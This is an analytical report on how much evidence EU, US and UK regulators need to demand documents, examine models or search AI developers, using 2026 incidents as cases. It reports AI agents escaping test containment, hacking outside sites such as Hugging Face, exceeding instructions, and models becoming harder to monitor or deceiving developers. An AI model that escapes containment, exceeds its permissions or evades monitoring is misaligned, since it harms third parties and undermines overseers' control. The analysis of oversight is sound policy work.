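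Officials can examine the model itself to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if its replies to their information requests are insufficient. They can also examine it to investigate systemic risks, without sending an information request first. The European Commission's text of Article 92 allows this second kind of examination "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, which implies that an alert isn't required. In both cases the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, and give the developer reasons for demanding access. Officials would struggle to write convincing reasons without evidence, so an external signal helps even though the article doesn't require one.

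Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to add safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a leaked document or a victim's log is not enough. But the next clause, which covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, mentions neither an evaluation nor any level of concern. Read literally, the article requires less evidence for a recall than for a new safeguard. A court would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall is the most drastic measure in the Act.

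A developer can offer the Commission commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, so neither side has to prove whether the model was dangerous.

### The scientific panel's alert

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, for example when the developer has not declared the model. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the developer.

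*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds the procedure for the panel's alerts. A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, which would mean 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, and it may close the alert without doing anything. If it asks the panel for more information, it can treat the alert as incomplete until it gets an answer.

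The panel needs a reason to suspect a model before it can send an alert, but the Office can open an evaluation without such a reason, so it does not have to wait for an alert. Alerts are mainly useful for forcing a decision that the Office might otherwise put off, and for recording that independent experts found grounds for concern.

The panel can use evidence from outside the company. Its members may gather information themselves, and three of them can ask for a public hearing with researchers, victims or companies. They could have used the researchers' file on the German wiki. However, the panel must name a contact at the developer, which is a problem for traces that nobody has linked to a developer. On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI agents had broken into its systems, the panel could have described a concrete danger but could not have said which developer to contact.

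A vague warning, such as Jacob Coxon's charges against Anthropic, would fail for the opposite reason: it names a developer but no concrete risk.

The panel also has a less demanding option. A member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task can ask the AI Office to send an information request if a third of the panel agrees (20 members of a full panel). The member must show that the task cannot go ahead without the information. The Office has two weeks to decide and can refuse.

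### Complaints from companies that use a model

Article 89 of the Act gives downstream providers, companies that build AI products on another company's model, the right to complain. One example is a travel company whose booking assistant runs on another firm's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint, and include enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. It encourages them to attach evidence but does not require it.

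These companies could be good witnesses, because they see how a model behaves across thousands of real tasks and keep their own logs. But they have to give their names, and a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier that could end its access to the model. The channel also covers only models that the developer has placed on the EU market, so companies can't use it to report a research prototype.

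Most victims of the 2026 incidents would not qualify to make a formal complaint. The operator of the German wiki, for example, was not building anything on OpenAI's models, so he could not have made one. He could not have used the European Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool* either, because it excludes breaches of the duties on model developers. He could still have written to the AI Office, which could have acted on his letter because Article 91 does not restrict where its information comes from. The advantage of a formal complaint over a letter is that if the Commission opens proceedings because of it, the complainant can comment before the Commission closes them.

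### Before a formal case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect that August, sets out the detailed rules. Under these rules, the Commission must open formal proceedings before it can fine a company, but not before it demands documents, evaluates a model or requires changes. A company can therefore face a very intrusive inquiry while the Commission still describes the case as informal.

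The Commission may ask for much more access than an ordinary account gives. It may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can reach. It may also tell the developer to switch off logs of what officials do, so that the company can't learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so officials who only want to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests would find it hard to justify asking for the weights.

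The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider their ties to the developer, including any contracts in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but could count against the people who know these models best, because many of them already work with the companies.

In an emergency, the Commission can take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It must find both an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on a first look. If a developer forgot to declare a harmless model, there would be a breach but no emergency. The same evidence will often support both findings, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and a model that keeps breaking into other people's computers suggests that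 its developer has not done so.

The Commission has a similar power in competition law but seldom uses it. The interim measures it imposed on the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019 were its first in 18 years. An AI developer could also argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not contain, since the new regulation is based on two articles about evaluations and the procedure for fines. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a developer to withdraw a model.

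### No surprise inspections of model developers

Neither the AI Act's articles on model developers nor the new regulation lets officials visit a developer's offices unannounced. Officials must demand documents or access in writing and set a deadline, which gives the company time to prepare. Lawmakers could have included a power of inspection, as they had in the Digital Services Act two years earlier. The Commission can use that law to inspect X's premises over Grok, but it has no equivalent power under the AI Act to inspect OpenAI's over a research model.

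AI products may be an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities police other AI systems under the EU's general regulation on product checks, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, which allows unannounced visits. If the AI Office has equivalent powers, it might be able to inspect a company over a product like ChatGPT, but it would still have difficulty using that inspection to look for evidence about an unreleased model.

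A surprise visit would also achieve less than in a cartel case. European officials cannot raid OpenAI's or Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and at a European sales office they might find few people who knew anything about a training run. But a power to inspect could still protect evidence that a company might delete after receiving a letter, such as employees' messages about whether to report an incident.

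### Stricter tests in competition law

Competition law shows what the AI Act might require if it allowed inspections. The Commission may search a company's offices without warning if it has sufficiently serious indicia, or signs, of an infringement. The signs don't have to prove the infringement, since the search is meant to find proof. But the Commission must have them before it orders the search, and it cannot use what it finds to justify the search afterwards.

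Officials must also properly record the evidence behind their suspicion. In February 2017, the Commission ordered inspections of Les Mousquetaires, the French group behind the Intermarché supermarkets, on suspicion that it had coordinated with its rival Casino. Much of the evidence came from interviews with 13 suppliers. Competition law requires officials to record such interviews formally, including by giving each supplier a copy to approve, but they had written only internal summaries. The Commission argued that this duty did not apply because it had not yet opened a formal investigation.

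The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in March 2023. Officials have to record any interview whose purpose is to gather information about a suspected infringement, even at this early stage. They had not recorded these interviews, so the Court disregarded them. The remaining evidence was too weak, so the Court annulled the inspection decision.

The judgment applies a rule of competition law that has no direct equivalent in the AI Act. But the AI Office would be wise to follow the rule when a victim or an employee phones with a warning. A developer that challenges an interim measure will ask what the Commission knew when it acted, and an official's private notes would be weak evidence of that.

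Britain requires suspicion even earlier. Under the Competition Act 1998, the Competition and Markets Authority needs "reasonable grounds for suspecting" a breach before it can open an investigation, and it generally has to open one before it can compel anyone to produce documents about a suspected cartel. In other areas of law, British courts have interpreted similar phrases to require both that the official actually suspects and that a reasonable person could suspect on the same facts. Suspicion is weaker than belief, and in 1969 the Privy Council, a British appeal court, described it as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking".

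A suspicion can therefore be reasonable even when an innocent explanation is more likely. In the earlier invented example, an employee's complaint raised the chance that a model was dangerous to about 23%. That might well satisfy the British test if the complaint was specific. The published evidence on the German wiki would probably also have met the test for suspecting that OpenAI was responsible for the agents, because the visits from the company's addresses and the sudden end of the agents' edits were objective facts that pointed to OpenAI. Officials would still have had to identify a law that the company might have broken.

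British officials need further grounds for some searches. A judge may issue a warrant if officials reasonably suspect that somebody would hide or destroy documents rather than hand them over. In 2024 the High Court held that officials could infer this from the secretive nature of an alleged cartel, without evidence that the particular person was likely to destroy anything. By analogy, signs that an AI developer had concealed an incident would justify a search better than signs that its model was dangerous.

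The three regimes therefore require different grounds for a first compulsory demand for documents. The British authority must suspect a breach, but it can then question companies it does not suspect. In an EU competition case, the Commission can also question a company it does not suspect, but its questions must relate to an infringement it suspects someone of committing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents without suspecting any infringement.

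### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, without naming the companies. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of. The check was routine, although the summer's break-ins had made the subject urgent.

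The inquiry then narrowed to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks by AI systems. The same day, just under ten weeks after its powers began, the Commission met the scientific panel to discuss loss of control. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient.

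That judgment alone does not allow the Office to use the first route to an evaluation, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, and the companies provided these documents voluntarily. If their replies to the formal requests are also inadequate, the Office can demand access to check compliance. It could already have used the systemic-risk route for any covered model. It may have preferred to ask first because requesting a written answer takes officials little effort and a false answer exposes the company to a fine.

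The panel has helped to write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the two companies for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The request for every instance is the most useful part, because outsiders had found many traces of OpenAI's agents but could not know how many they had missed. If another victim later reports an incident that a company left out, the omission could itself be grounds for a fine. Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

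The Commission's account of that meeting does not mention a qualified alert. Officials did not need one, because both companies had admitted the main facts.

A failure to report may be easier to prove than a dangerous propensity. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report required by the AI Act about its agents' attack on RubyGems in May. Officials can establish that from their own files without examining a model. But the attack happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August, and OpenAI could argue that it cannot be fined for earlier conduct. The Commission might answer that the duty to report continued after that date.

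Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, though Stanciuc notes that the Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies. The implementing regulation does not say how much evidence the Commission needs to open proceedings. The Commission can already use all its investigative powers, so opening proceedings would mainly put the companies at risk of a fine of up to 3% of their yearly sales. If the Commission then sent them preliminary findings, they would have at least 21 days to respond and could ask to see the evidence against them.

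Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers in September that the Commission could recall models, and told them to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would accomplish little after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never sold the main model involved and has since withdrawn it from its own staff. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, points out that a company can always say it has shut down one model and is using another. He would rather focus on powers that could prevent the next incident, and suggests keeping a developer's models off the internet until the developer has fixed the problem.

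### The research exemption

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. The Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, as well as models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI's main model fits that description closely, since the company built it as a research prototype and was testing it when the agents broke out.

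Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Such a law is hard to apply to a model that harms people without ever becoming a product. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. This is sensible safety policy, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. But the position is harder to defend legally when the company never releases the model, since the exemption covers the same period in which the Commission says the duties apply.

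The exemption has an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but OpenAI had intended to keep them inside a test environment. No court has decided whether the exception applies when containment fails. A company could argue that it does not, because the company never intended to test the system outside. The Commission could answer that a test that attacks real companies is no longer laboratory research, whatever the developer intended.

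A more promising argument concerns the other models that both companies sell in Europe, whose risks they have to manage. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If OpenAI tested a commercial model with the same faulty containment, or used the prototype's training methods in a product, the breach would be evidence about a model the Act clearly covers. Only one of the three models involved in Anthropic's break-ins was an unreleased research model, so the exemption may not cover the other two, depending on when Anthropic put them on the European market.

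Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, which also weakens the company's position. OpenAI may have done so only as a precaution and could still dispute the law's scope later, but it would have to explain why it reported an incident it considered exempt.

Because of this dispute, evidence that connects misbehaviour to a model on sale in Europe may be more useful to the AI Office than evidence of worse misbehaviour by a prototype. An outsider who finds traces of an agent will usually have trouble telling which kind of model it ran on, so the Office should ask early which models were involved and when each went on the market. If a company refuses to answer on the grounds that its model is exempt, the Office may be unable to compel the facts that would show the law applies, which is the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. OpenAI and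 Anthropic both replied to the requests, so this problem has not yet arisen.

### Too low or too high

A developer might fairly complain that the early thresholds are too low. Officials can demand access to a model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable files, without stating that they suspect a breach or getting a judge's approval first. The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, and its leaders are politicians who may want to look tough after alarming headlines. Competition law's test of serious indicia exists partly to prevent fishing expeditions, in which officials search a company in the hope of finding something.

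This complaint is stronger for access to weights than for letters asking for information. A developer can answer a focused question about an incident with little effort, and a regulator that needed grounds for asking could not ask when the company held all the evidence. Access to weights creates a new risk of theft, and the AI Act gives little guidance on how much evidence justifies it. The duty to give reasons, the rule that access must suit the evaluation, and the right to challenge a decision in court provide some protection. The Commission could add more by explaining in each request for weights which external signal prompted it and why less intrusive access would not be enough.

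Others think the Act requires too much at the later stages. The Commission has to evaluate a model before it can demand new safeguards under Article 93, and an evaluation takes time even if the danger is obvious from a victim's records. Interim measures are faster, but they require a breach, so a company that had followed every rule could argue that the Commission has no right to stop its dangerous model. The research exemption might block both. In an open letter to EU leaders described by Uuk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories call on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market as needed. They also warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask for the means to verify claims about compute and test results.

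The letter's second point seems more important than a lower threshold. In the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries, the Commission had ample grounds for suspicion, many of them from the companies' own admissions, but it was less able to check the companies' answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36 when the powers began. The six-day investigation at OpenAI alone produced more text than three experienced researchers could read unaided. If the Office tried to send such a team to every large developer, a shortage of qualified people would limit it long before a lack of legal grounds did.

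## How much suspicion American law requires

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so federal officials who suspect an AI developer have to use powers that Congress wrote for businesses in general. Courts apply different tests to document demands, visits to premises and criminal searches.

| Step | What officials must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents or testimony | A lawful purpose, relevance and a reasonably definite request | A court, if the company refuses |
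| Inspection of premises | Evidence of a violation, or a neutral plan that selected the site | A judge, beforehand |
| Inspection in a closely regulated industry | A law that limits when and how inspectors may visit | A court, usually afterwards |
| Criminal search | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | A judge, beforehand |

### Demands for documents

In the 1940s the Labor Department demanded records from a newspaper publisher to find out whether the federal minimum wage and overtime law covered it and whether it had complied. The publisher objected that officials had no evidence of a violation and had not shown that the law applied. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946) the Supreme Court sided with the department. It reasoned that a demand for papers is not a physical search, so officials do not need probable cause. The demand must serve a lawful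 purpose, seek documents relevant to that purpose, and not be too broad or vague.

*Oklahoma Press* removes much of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. If a legislature gives an agency subpoena power, the agency can demand a developer's compute records to find out whether the law covers the developer's model, but it still has to know which company to ask.

Four years later, in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. The FTC had ordered several salt producers to stop certain trade practices, and later demanded reports showing that they had complied. The Court held that the agency could look into a probable violation without first accusing anyone. The demand was valid if the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the request was not too vague and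 the information was reasonably relevant. The Court added that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or just to make sure that it is not.

The FTC's usual tool today is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that it can issue before it opens a case. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the FTC needs "reason to believe" that the recipient may have information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices. It can therefore question a cloud company, an outside evaluator or a victim without suspecting any of them of breaking the law.

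The statute also requires each demand to state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law that conduct may have broken. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied a similar rule to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and refused to enforce one of its demands because the bureau had described its purpose too vaguely.

A company that objects can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow its demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Judges seldom refuse. Under *Morton Salt*, they may expect a company to have tried to negotiate before arguing that a demand is excessive.

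### Entering the premises

Officials need more than this to enter a building without the owner's consent. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspectors needed one, but did not require them to suspect a violation in that particular apartment. They could get a warrant by showing that they were following reasonable standards for inspecting the area, based for example on the age of its buildings or the time since the last inspection.

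*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) extended the rule to workplaces. A federal safety inspector tried to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical business, and the owner turned him away. The inspector had no warrant and had received no complaint about the business. The Court held that he needed a warrant, which he could get either with specific evidence of a violation or by showing that the agency had chosen the business under a neutral plan.

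A law on AI inspections could use both routes. Officials might visit each large developer on a fixed rotation and make an extra visit when a victim's records pointed to that developer.

Inspectors do not need a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a scrapyard that dismantled cars, set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for that regulation, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused to add hotels to these industries and counted only four in its past decisions: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and scrapyards.

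Supporters of surprise inspections could argue that AI belongs on that list because the companies' own leaders warn of catastrophe. In the hotel case the Court noted that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public, which is harder to say of a model that can break into other organisations' servers. But the exception rests partly on the idea that anyone entering such a trade expects close supervision, and frontier AI has had specific laws for only about a year. Lawmakers would be safer requiring a warrant that officials can get without suspicion if they inspect on a fixed schedule.

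### Criminal searches and anonymous tips

Police who want to search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant based on probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court described probable cause as a "fair probability" of finding evidence in a particular place. The Court has declined to set a percentage, but officers do not have to show that their belief is more likely true than false.

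*Gates* is also the leading case on anonymous tips. In May 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of dealing drugs. The letter said Sue would drive their car to Florida and leave it there to be loaded with drugs, and Lance would fly down a few days later to drive it back. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight to Florida. Federal agents watched him land, go to a motel room registered in his wife's name, and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a warrant on this evidence, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

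Illinois courts had thrown out the evidence because the rule at the time required police to show both that a tipster was reliable and how the tipster knew. The letter showed neither. The Supreme Court replaced this rule with an overall judgment, in which strong evidence on one point can make up for weak evidence on another. It agreed that the letter alone was not enough, but the police had confirmed several predictions that a stranger could not easily have made, so the writer probably also knew about the drugs. The letter wrongly said that Sue would fly home after leaving the car, but the Court did not require a tip to be right about everything.

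Whether a tip justifies suspicion depends partly on which of its details police confirm. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a Miami bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him, searched him and discovered a gun, but the Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful. The matching shirt showed that the caller had seen the man, but not that the caller knew he had a gun.

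Suppose an anonymous message accuses an AI developer of testing agents with their safeguards off, and gives the address of the developer's data centre. Confirming the address would add almost no support to the accusation, because anyone could look it up. If the message also predicted that the agents would upload software from three named accounts the following Tuesday, and the uploads appeared, the sender would probably have inside knowledge, and officials would have much better reason to believe the claim about the safeguards. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency with authority over the subject could demand the test records without confirming any part of the message.

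Even a well-documented break-in by an AI agent may not justify a criminal search of its developer. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to investigate a cover-up, such as employees destroying records or lying to federal officials.

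### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the investigation began more than two months earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it began before the unreleased OpenAI model went rogue.

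If those dates are right, neither the breach nor Anthropic's later disclosures can have prompted the investigation. The FTC has not said publicly what did. Early reports from CBS and ABC did not identify the conduct under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Under *Morton Salt*, an agency does not need evidence to start an investigation.

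By the time the FTC sent its first known demands, on 14 October, it had plenty of public evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves disclosed that their agents had exceeded instructions and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The demands to the two companies ran to more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

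On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC plans to send demands to more organisations.

One of them may be METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic. Capelouto and Gold describe METR as a subject of the investigation, but according to Bot Mutiny, CBS said only that the FTC planned to request information from it. METR would be a valuable source because it has seen evidence Anthropic redacted from its published findings. But developers may be less willing to let evaluators in if the FTC can obtain everything they see. The agency could partly avoid this problem by requesting the redacted evidence from Anthropic instead.

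### Linking a danger to unfairness or deception

The most important limit on the FTC is what it can investigate, because Congress did not give it a general power to police dangerous technology. It can use its consumer protection powers to demand information from AI developers only when it is investigating unfair or deceptive practices, and to win a case it must prove that such a practice occurred.

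A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This is probably why the FTC asked for marketing materials. If a company advertises that its agents stay within the limits users set, but its own tests show that they often exceed them, the FTC can compare the advertising with the test results. A company is harder to accuse of deception if it promises nothing about a risk, and it may not have advertised a research prototype at all.

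Unfairness can cover a danger that nobody lied about. The FTC has to show three things:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The words "likely to cause" mean that the FTC does not have to wait for an injury. The victims also do not have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company liable because fraudsters had used its website to create cheques on strangers' bank accounts, and the company had done too little to check who owned the accounts. In 2015 another appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel chain Wyndham over weak computer security, which hackers had exploited three times to steal customers' data.

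By analogy, the FTC could argue that it is unfair to test hacking agents in an environment they can escape from. Hugging Face's log would be good evidence that OpenAI's containment had failed. The FTC would still have to show that the failure injured consumers or was likely to, but the main known victim was a company. Proof that ordinary users had lost data or money would help the FTC more than proof that the agents were exceptionally skilled.

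A model's dangerous propensity would be even harder to fit into this test if the company had properly contained the model. An employee might leak convincing evidence that a prototype deceives its developers, but if nobody outside the company uses the prototype, it may not be likely to injure any consumer. The FTC could probably still demand the test results, because courts interpret relevance broadly at this stage, but it might then find that it had no case.

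Even a successful case may do little at first, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company later breaks it. To stop a practice sooner, the agency has to persuade a federal judge that it is likely to win and that an injunction is in the public interest.

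### What California's attorney general can do

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, the state attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or file a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident the act covers, or breaking its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025).

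SB 53 does not give the attorney general power to examine models, but a general state law lets the heads of California's departments, including the attorney general, subpoena documents and testimony about matters within their jurisdiction. In 1961, the state's Supreme Court adopted much the same test as *Morton Salt*. The attorney general could therefore use a subpoena to find out how much compute a developer used to train a model, and so whether SB 53 applies.

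The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would have been enough for the attorney general to demand OpenAI's internal record of its decision to release the model. The attorney general would not have had to settle first whether the group had misread OpenAI's safety framework. To win a penalty, however, the state would have had to prove that OpenAI broke the framework.

The attorney general can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. A judge could in principle use it to halt a particular kind of testing, but a developer would argue that SB 53 already sets the rules for such risks.

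Other states are using consumer protection laws too. Eight sued OpenAI on the day of the FTC's demands, alleging that it made misleading claims about its chatbot's safety. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing an Axios report that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents. A press report is more than enough to justify a subpoena, but a judge asked to restrict a product will usually want sworn evidence or the company's own documents.

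### Fishing expeditions and political misuse

Critics believe *Morton Salt* gives agencies too much freedom. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission Agrees To Permanently End Administrative Investigation of Nonprofit* (2026) accuses the FTC of using its demands to go on "fishing expeditions" and press companies into settlements. It quotes a 2017 finding by the American Bar Association's antitrust section that broad demands had often led to "astronomical costs". Anthropic and OpenAI can afford the lawyers, but a nonprofit evaluator might struggle to. An investigation that finds nothing can also hurt a company's business. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was pitching its share sale to investors.

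A low threshold for demands also makes it easier for officials to choose targets for political reasons. A recent example is the FTC's demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent their own demands, which federal courts blocked as probable retaliation for the group's speech. In May 2025 the FTC, under its new chairman Andrew Ferguson, sent Media Matters a 16-page demand as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. The FTC asked for financial records and details of how the group evaluates news sources, among other things.

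Companies normally can't challenge an FTC demand until the agency goes to court to enforce it. Media Matters sued at once, arguing that the demand was already discouraging its reporting and driving away partners. A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025, and the D.C. Circuit left that ruling in place by two votes to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

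The majority presumed that agencies act in good faith, but found unusually strong evidence against that presumption. The demand was very broad and left out the required explanation of what the FTC was investigating. Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" while seeking the chairmanship, and had since hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, pointed out that the FTC had sent 17 demands in the same investigation, and that the record contained no statement about Media Matters by any FTC decision-maker from before the investigation. The FTC warned that the injunction could endanger government investigations more widely, according to Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*.

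The appeals court never gave a final ruling. In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other groups, after settling what it called related claims against major advertisers (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026)). On 4 May, Media Matters (2026) announced a binding settlement that bars the FTC from sending it a similar demand again. The group believes the FTC wanted to avoid losing the appeal. One of the other two groups, the news-rating company NewsGuard, was still pursuing its own case in October (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

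The Supreme Court has also made it easier for some recipients of government demands for information to challenge them early. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided on 29 April 2026, it unanimously allowed a religious nonprofit to challenge a New Jersey demand for donor information in federal court. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain that the demand injured the nonprofit even before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors. METR could make a similar argument if officials asked who funds it, but the case would be much less useful to an AI company asked for its test results.

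Anthropic could try to argue retaliation. Its chief executive has publicly called for slower AI development, and it warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. Ferguson has accused AI firms of frightening the public to get rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. He also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal group on AI, which accused Anthropic in October of "fraudulent" use of government systems.

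But Anthropic would have a weaker case than Media Matters did. Ferguson's remark was about AI firms in general, OpenAI received a demand too, and the investigation began before Anthropic's chief executive published his September essay calling for a slowdown. The D.C. Circuit also noted that an agency with a retaliatory motive may still win if it would have sent the same demand anyway. The break-ins Anthropic itself disclosed would give the FTC a strong argument that it would have sent the demand regardless.

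An agency therefore has good reason to record its evidence for a demand, even though *Morton Salt* does not require evidence. A dated file of victims' logs, press reports and company admissions would help show a judge that the agency was investigating a danger rather than punishing a critic. The FTC opened its AI investigation before the July disclosures, so unless it can show what prompted the investigation, it may have to rely on what it learned later.

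## Combining weak signals

A regulator will probably have to rely on several weak signals, because one piece of evidence will seldom settle the matter. It might have a slightly worrying test result, an anonymous tip and a data centre that seems to use too much electricity. None of these would justify much alone, but together they might, depending on how likely the danger was to begin with and whether the signals really come from different sources.

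### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An official thinks there is a 2% chance (odds of 1 to 49) that a company's new model has a dangerous, undisclosed hacking ability. The official then receives a bad result from a probe of the public product (likelihood ratio 3), an anonymous tip (ratio 4), and compute records from the company that show an anomaly (ratio 1.5).

If the signals are independent, the official can multiply the prior odds by all three ratios, following the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021):

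1/49 × 3 × 4 × 1.5 = 18/49, which is a probability of 18/67, or about 27%

No signal alone would have raised the probability above 8%.

Now suppose the anonymous tipster had only read the probe's published result and passed it on. The tip adds nothing, so its ratio is 1 and the odds are only 4.5 to 49, or a probability of about 8%. The official's file would show a test result, a message and a compute record in either case, so somebody has to ask the tipster how they know.

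Many cases will fall in between, such as when an employee saw something alarming at work but wrote in only because the probe was in the news. The official should then estimate how much more likely such a tip is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless, given that the bad result is already public. Publicity also prompts mistaken tips about harmless models, so this ratio might fall from 4 to 2, which would make the final probability about 16%.

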